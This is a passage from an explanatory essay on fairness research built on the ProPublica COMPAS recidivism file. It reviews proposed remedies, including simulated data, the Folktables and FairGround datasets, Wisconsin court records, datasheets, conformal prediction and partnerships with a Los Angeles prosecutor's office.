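Model 1 does better on the published file and Model 2 does better on the corrected one, although neither model has changed. The ranking changes when p is about 41.4%, which is between the values of p in the two files. The example assumes that the correction leaves both models' error rates the same, as it nearly did for COMPAS. Retraining the models on the corrected file could make the difference larger or smaller.

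Whether the error in the ProPublica file makes the wrong method look best depends partly on what a paper measures. A ranking by equalised odds uses only the error rates within each group, so it would hardly change as long as those rates stayed the same. A ranking by calibration or precision could change, because both depend on how many people have a new arrest.

The error matters little in a comparison that ignores outcomes, such as the one by Akash and colleagues. Their tool looks for people who would receive a different decision from a program if only their race, sex or age were different, so it doesn't use information about whether they were arrested again. Three of their six simple test programs use records from the COMPAS data. On one of these, which uses sex directly, the new tool found all 206 people whose decision would change, and an older tool found 100. Removing the people whom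 ProPublica wrongly included would change these numbers somewhat but is unlikely to reverse so large a lead.

Correcting the file would not make every ranking reliable, since some methods win only because of the random sample their models were trained on. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, concludes that choosing between a few individual models is an unreliable way to compare fairness. When the researchers combined many models' predictions on German Credit, as they had on the COMPAS data, the differences in fairness between groups were too small to distinguish statistically.

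## Proposed remedies and what each would fix

Correcting the ProPublica file would not solve most of the problem, because the file would still record arrests in only one county, and most papers would still use it only to rank algorithms. Bao and colleagues therefore propose changes to how researchers work, and others have built datasets and software that address some of the same faults. Some of these remedies would keep arrest records out of experiments that don't need them, while others would give researchers who want to study the courts better records or better questions.

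### Simulated defendants

Some authors use COMPAS only because reviewers seem to expect real data. Bao and colleagues want reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead. This deals directly with decontextualisation, because simulated data has no real police or courts behind it for researchers to misunderstand. Simulations also suit conference deadlines because authors can write them quickly.

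In a simulation, unlike in real arrest records, the researcher decides who reoffends and which of those people the police catch. The researcher can then compare a method's results on the simulated arrests with its results on all the simulated reoffending.

One objection to simulations is that an author can build one to suit the method. In the earlier example, there were 200 new arrests among 1,000 people in group C and 100 among 1,000 in group D. At least two simulated worlds would produce that record. In one, 400 people in each group reoffend, and police arrest half of them in group C and a quarter in group D. In the other, 400 people reoffend in group C and 200 in group D, and police arrest half of them in both groups.

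Suppose two algorithms each flag 600 people from groups C and D, and within each group both flag reoffenders before anyone else. One flags 300 people in each group. The other flags two people for every recorded arrest, or 400 in group C and 200 in group D.

| | Equal flags | Flags in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups reoffend equally** | | |
| Reoffenders flagged, C and D | 75% and 75% | 100% and 50% |
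| Harmless people flagged, C and D | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| **Group C reoffends twice as often** | | |
| Reoffenders flagged, C and D | 75% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Harmless people flagged, C and D | 0 and 100 | 0 and 0 |

The equal-flags algorithm looks fair if the groups reoffend at the same rate, and its rival makes no mistakes if they reoffend at different rates. Each inventor could assume the case that favors their own algorithm and report a clear win, and no one could tell from the arrest records which inventor was right.

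An author can answer the objection by running the method in many simulated worlds and reporting where it starts to fail. This tests what Bao and colleagues call assumption stability, meaning that an algorithm still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, the author could raise the arrest rate in group D step by step from a quarter to a half. A reviewer could ask for this test without knowing anything about courts.

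Simulations can become benchmarks too. In the survey by Fabris and colleagues, the tenth most used dataset was an artificial one that Zafar and co-authors made for a 2017 paper, and seven articles used it. So this remedy would not stop researchers from repeating earlier experiments, although a repeated simulation is less likely to mislead anyone about real defendants.

### Census data in place of arrest records

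Researchers who want real data can use sources other than the police. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) set out to replace Adult, the most popular fairness dataset. They traced it to the 1994 survey it came from and rebuilt it with exact incomes, whereas the original records only whether a person earned more than $50,000.

In 1994 that threshold was at the 76th percentile of American incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard model was correct for 91.4% of Black people and 85% of people overall, since almost all the Black people in the data had incomes below the threshold. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, both the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost in closing them changed.

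Their replacement, a software package called Folktables, uses data from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends the survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and they must answer it by law. Folktables offers five prediction tasks for every state and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018. The table gives the national figures for 2018. The "constant answer" column shows the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the more common answer.

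| What the model predicts | People | Constant answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance, for people under 65 on low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago, for people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

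The state-by-state data show why one dataset is a weak test of a method. A method that re-encodes records before training cut the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another method, which sets separate cut-offs for each group, reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that met demographic parity in one state could violate it in another, although models stayed about equally fair from year to year.

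A larger dataset did not reduce the racial gap in a model's true positive rate. The rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people on the 49,531 records of the rebuilt 1994 data, and 14.8 points higher on 1.6 million records from 2018. Ding and colleagues explain that people's real circumstances remain unequal and that no amount of survey data makes income fully predictable.

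Folktables lets an author test a general method on data about real people without using police records, so it weakens the case for using COMPAS as a default. It does not change the focus on methods. Ding and colleagues say they use census data to study algorithms, not inequality, and cite Bao and colleagues for the distinction.

Users can still treat the new data as carelessly as the old. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) tests a general method on the income task. It names Alabama as the source when it introduces the data and California when it describes the task. It also uses the $50,000 income threshold. Ding and colleagues kept that threshold so that the task could replace Adult, but they offer others.

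### Forty-four datasets instead of three

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reliance on a few datasets with FairGround, a corpus of 44 tables with between 118 and 3.2 million records each. Software downloads each table from its original source, prepares it by fixed rules, and splits it for training and testing. Researchers who use the default settings would at least compare algorithms on the same version of a table, whereas the COMPAS papers handled race in eight different ways. The corpus also records which outcome is good for the person concerned, so a user who follows it will not treat "high risk" as the good outcome.

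The 44 datasets come from only 22 sources, three of them artificial. They include ten versions of Folktables, four each of the German credit and Bank Marketing data, and three of the ProPublica file. Nearly 60% of the datasets are American.

The corpus still supports a useful experiment. Simson and colleagues paired the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases, then ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary model on each, with five random splits. The main run took 11 hours on a 76-core machine, and the experiment produced 5,440 models. No method consistently performed best, and methods often changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01.

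They also found that three of the seven methods never came first on either fairness metric for Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, but each came first on at least one other dataset in the full corpus. A researcher who used only those three datasets could have dismissed a method that works well elsewhere. This is good evidence that testing on more datasets changes conclusions about algorithms.

It is less useful for drawing conclusions about courts. FairGround's main ProPublica table has 6,172 rows, the same number as the subset ProPublica published in 2016, so it still contains people whom Barenstein's two-year correction would remove.

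The recommended collections create another difficulty because the procedure behind them selects for statistical variety and ignores whether a fairness algorithm is appropriate in the setting. Simson and colleagues wrote it for researchers who cannot test on every dataset, and it picks datasets on which the fairness methods behave as differently as possible. Its collection of five consists of two Folktables tasks, a heart disease dataset, mortgage applications, and records of police stops in New York City. Its collection of 22 includes all three versions of the ProPublica file. If reviewers adopted the five as a standard, they would replace data on arrests in Broward County with data on police stops in New York. Simson and colleagues warn that their work could encourage a benchmarking culture with a superficial idea of fairness.

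### A million and a half Wisconsin cases

Researchers who want to study criminal justice need better records. For *WCLD* (2023), Ash, Goel and colleagues paid the Wisconsin Supreme Court $12,500 for a year's electronic access to court records. They downloaded about 11 million, of which 2.5 million were criminal, and turned them into a free dataset of 1,476,967 cases from 2000 to 2018.

Each row describes one case and gives the defendant's sex, race and age, the type and severity of the offence, the number of earlier offences, the sentence, statistics on the neighbourhood, and codes for the judge and the county. The label is 1 if the person committed a new offence within two years of the judgment, according to the court records. Ash and colleagues excluded dismissed cases, which avoids a fault that Lum and colleagues found in San Francisco, where charges that later failed still raised people's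 risk ratings.

WCLD's size solves some problems outright. ProPublica's Broward County subset includes 11 Native American defendants, while WCLD has 63,862 cases with Native American defendants. A boosted-tree model trained on WCLD had a false positive rate of 32.7% for Native American defendants and 20.2% for Hispanic defendants, a disparity nobody could have measured with the Broward County data. The model's overall accuracy was 65.9% and varied by only about 0.2 points between random splits, so chance would seldom determine which of two algorithms scored higher.

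The dataset's size does not help with missing outcomes. People in prison have little opportunity to reoffend outside, so Ash and colleagues treat the outcome as missing for anyone sentenced to more than 180 days. This affects 12.9% of cases with African American defendants and 6.7% of cases with white defendants. In the remaining cases, 46.4% and 40.3% reoffended, respectively, a gap of 6.1 points. If none of the African American defendants with missing outcomes would have reoffended and all of the white ones would have, the true gap would be about −4 points. It would be about 16 points if the assumptions were reversed. Both extremes are unlikely, but adding more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range.

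The data still contain no record of the time people actually served or of offences outside Wisconsin. To label violent crimes, Ash and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 classify about 45,000 charge descriptions. It sometimes classified the same description differently on a second attempt, and they had no correct labels to check its answers against. They conclude that careful curation could not remove some of these limits, including the bias in the label.

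WCLD also describes a different decision from ProPublica's file. It follows people from judgment, after a conviction, so it cannot show what would have happened to someone awaiting trial. The original records include bail decisions, but the published dataset omits them.

Whether WCLD restores context therefore depends on the user. Someone studying how sentences differ between Wisconsin judges can use the judge codes, request the real county names, and find out how each county polices, while someone who only needs one more dataset to satisfy reviewers can ignore all of that. Ash and colleagues hope for both kinds of use. The feedback loop has not yet brought WCLD into FairGround, a corpus published two years later.

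### Datasheets

Bao and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers write datasheets for criminal justice data. The standard form has more than fifty questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The answers are meant to restore the context that a plain table loses.

Documenting datasets is slow but feasible. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and shorter descriptions of more than 200 other datasets, with corrections from 79 people who had created or knew the datasets. Ash and colleagues published a datasheet with WCLD, which includes the court system's warning that the agency filing a case generally supplies the defendant's race and that the entry is subjective.

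There is little sign that documentation changes what researchers do. The statistician Ulrike Grömping documented the mistake about sex in the German credit data in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that made it. Barenstein's account of the two-year error had a similar reception. Fabris and colleagues call the problem sparsity, meaning that the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. A warning built into the software that loads a dataset might reach more of them than a separate document.

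### Stating where a method fails

Authors can also document their algorithms by stating what a method assumes about the world and when the assumption would be false. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) do this unusually well in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*. They wanted to forecast who would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of release, using a random sample of 300,000 people at arraignment (the hearing where a court reads out the charges) in one urban jurisdiction.

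One study trained a model on white defendants only and applied it to everyone, so that it would treat a Black defendant like a white one with the same record. The model still predicted violence for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of white ones, because the groups' records differed. The study then recalculated the results for Black defendants, giving more weight to those whose records resembled white defendants' records, and the share predicted to be violent fell from 41% to 29%.

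Berk and Kuchibhotla point out that the new weights change only the summary table, though many papers would have reported the result as a success. Every Black defendant still has the same forecast, and the model still predicts violence too often for them.

One proposed remedy uses *conformal prediction sets* for individual forecasts. An ordinary classifier always names one outcome, even when the odds are 51 to 49. The conformal method scores how poorly each possible outcome fits the model's estimate, compares that score with those of past cases, and keeps every outcome whose score is not unusually high. The answer can be "violent arrest", "no violent arrest" or "either". Over many people, the set contains the true outcome about 95% of the time. For eight of 15 randomly chosen Black defendants, the answer was "either".

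Berk and Kuchibhotla also apply the 95% to forecasts that name one outcome, which overstates their accuracy. A forecast of "either" is never wrong, so all the errors are in the forecasts that name one outcome. If the 15 defendants are typical, about 11% of those would be wrong.

To extend the guarantee from white to Black defendants by reweighting, they must assume that people of both races with the same record are equally likely to have a new arrest. They call this assumption "implausible". They explain that their forecasts describe a world where the police treat both groups alike, and may underestimate a Black defendant's chance of arrest in the present one. The reweighting barely moved the thresholds in these data, so they conclude that they did not need the assumption. They add that the method requires past and future cases to come from the same population, which would not hold if the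 court had changed its arraignment policies substantially in the meantime.

These statements were short, and a defence lawyer could use them without following the mathematics, by asking whether the county has changed its bail rules since the researchers collected the data. They do not change the focus on methods, but they make it harder for a reader to mistake the method for a finding about courts.

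### Changing what reviewers ask for

Datasheets and simulations will not spread if authors expect reviewers to penalise them for leaving out a familiar dataset. Bao and colleagues therefore want reviewers to accept papers without COMPAS and conference organisers to enforce rules on the documentation and acceptable use of criminal justice data.

A conference rule is the only remedy aimed at both the publication workflow and the benchmark loop, because a conference can make it safe for every author to drop the ProPublica file at once. A short rule could require authors who use arrest or court records to say what question they can answer with those records but not with other data, and could bar reviewers from counting the absence of such records against a paper. Kher and colleagues could have complied by replacing one appendix table, and a paper testing a published claim about COMPAS would need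 no changes.

The rule described here would give reviewers one more thing to check, and readers would lose some direct comparisons with older results. Reviewers who don't know the courts might also accept a weak justification. Existing conference rules are much stricter for new datasets than for reused ones, and no major conference has tried this rule, so there is no evidence on whether it would work. A trial at ICLR would be easy to evaluate because its reviews are public.

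### An agency's own question

The most demanding proposal is to work with people inside the justice system. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a project between researchers at the University of Chicago and the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours. A unit in the office wanted to offer people repeatedly charged with minor offences a social services plan instead of the usual sentence. Staff had too little time to write a plan between a booking and the prosecutor's decision, so they wanted to write plans in advance, and estimated that they might complete about 150.

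Because of that limit, the researchers trained models to identify the 150 people most likely to have a new jail booking or a new case with the office within six months. They used records of 2.5 million cases from 1995 to 2017, which they received and linked to 1.5 million people. They always trained on earlier years and tested on the following six months, because a random split would have let the models learn from cases later than the ones they were tested on.

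At the start of 2017, 415,614 people had more than one earlier case or booking, and 4.4% of them returned within six months. Of the 150 people the model flagged, 109 (73%) returned. The researchers then made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had the outcomes. When the office sent the new records in 2018, 104 of the 150 (69%) had returned.

The setting also determined the fairness metric. A flag brought a person extra help, and the office would use the plan only if the person came back, so a wrong flag mainly wasted staff time. People who came back and had no plan waiting lost out. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared recall (the true positive rate) between racial groups, and found that the list left out too many Hispanic people. When they adjusted the cut-off for each group and kept the list at 150, the share of listed people who returned fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or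 from 109 people to 106. The office could instead keep the original 150 and equalise recall by adding 68 people.

This design avoids several of the faults in the ProPublica experiments. The office wanted to know who would return to it, and a new booking or case measures exactly that, though it is a poor measure of crime. The researchers also knew what a flag would lead to.

The project did not show that the plans help anyone. Rodolfa and colleagues assume that they do, and say the office should test this rigorously and regularly. The people most likely to return may also be those a plan helps least. Imai and colleagues found the same gap between risk and benefit with cash bail. When the paper appeared, the office was still setting up the system.

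A lack of staff time is a common obstacle to reform. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes stalled reforms in policing, prosecutions and jails in New York City. Chohlas-Wood, who runs a research lab at New York University and was once the police department's director of analytics, argues that reforms place "information burdens" on busy public servants, who have to examine cases more closely and weigh alternatives to the usual response, and that the city cannot afford to hire enough people for this work. On this view, software could help an agency by gathering what is already in its files, a different task from scoring defendants. The Los Angeles unit also lacked staff time, and a tool that drafted case histories might have let it serve far more than 150 people.

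### The price of partnership

When a researcher works with an agency, the agency usually chooses the question and controls the data. Rodolfa and colleagues worked under strict data use agreements, so outsiders cannot rerun their analysis. One co-author directed the unit that would use the model. The researchers acknowledge that their list of likely returners could do harm in the wrong agency's hands, and report that they worked closely with the organisations involved to prevent it. Readers have to trust them on this, and a prosecutor's office that holds such a list could one day use it for something else.

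Bao and colleagues add that reform work legitimizes the present system. A researcher who joins a prosecutor's project therefore takes a side in the dispute over whether to improve that system or replace it, even if the project is good.

Researchers who partner with an agency can sometimes publish unwelcome results. Danser and colleagues depended on Dane County's courts for their trial and published a null result after the county had adopted the tool. An agreement signed before anyone sees the results, guaranteeing the right to publish, would protect other researchers who do the same, but it would not give them a say in which questions the agency asks.

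### Whether a sound benchmark could exist

Bao and colleagues doubt that a beneficial and ethical benchmark can exist for a system like criminal justice, and they leave the question to future work. A benchmark fixes a set of records and a score so that researchers can compare algorithms over many years. But courts change their rules, police change whom they arrest, and judges respond to the tools they receive, so the algorithm that did best on the old records might no longer be the best.

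The Los Angeles test comes close to a sensible benchmark. It had a clear question, a label that matched it, and outcomes nobody could have seen in advance. But it was valid only for one office and for a limited time. Rodolfa and colleagues expect the model to get worse as laws and social conditions change, and advise the office to keep re-evaluating it and retrain it when needed. Other agencies could run similar tests on their own records, but a conference could not use any one of them to rank fairness algorithms in general.
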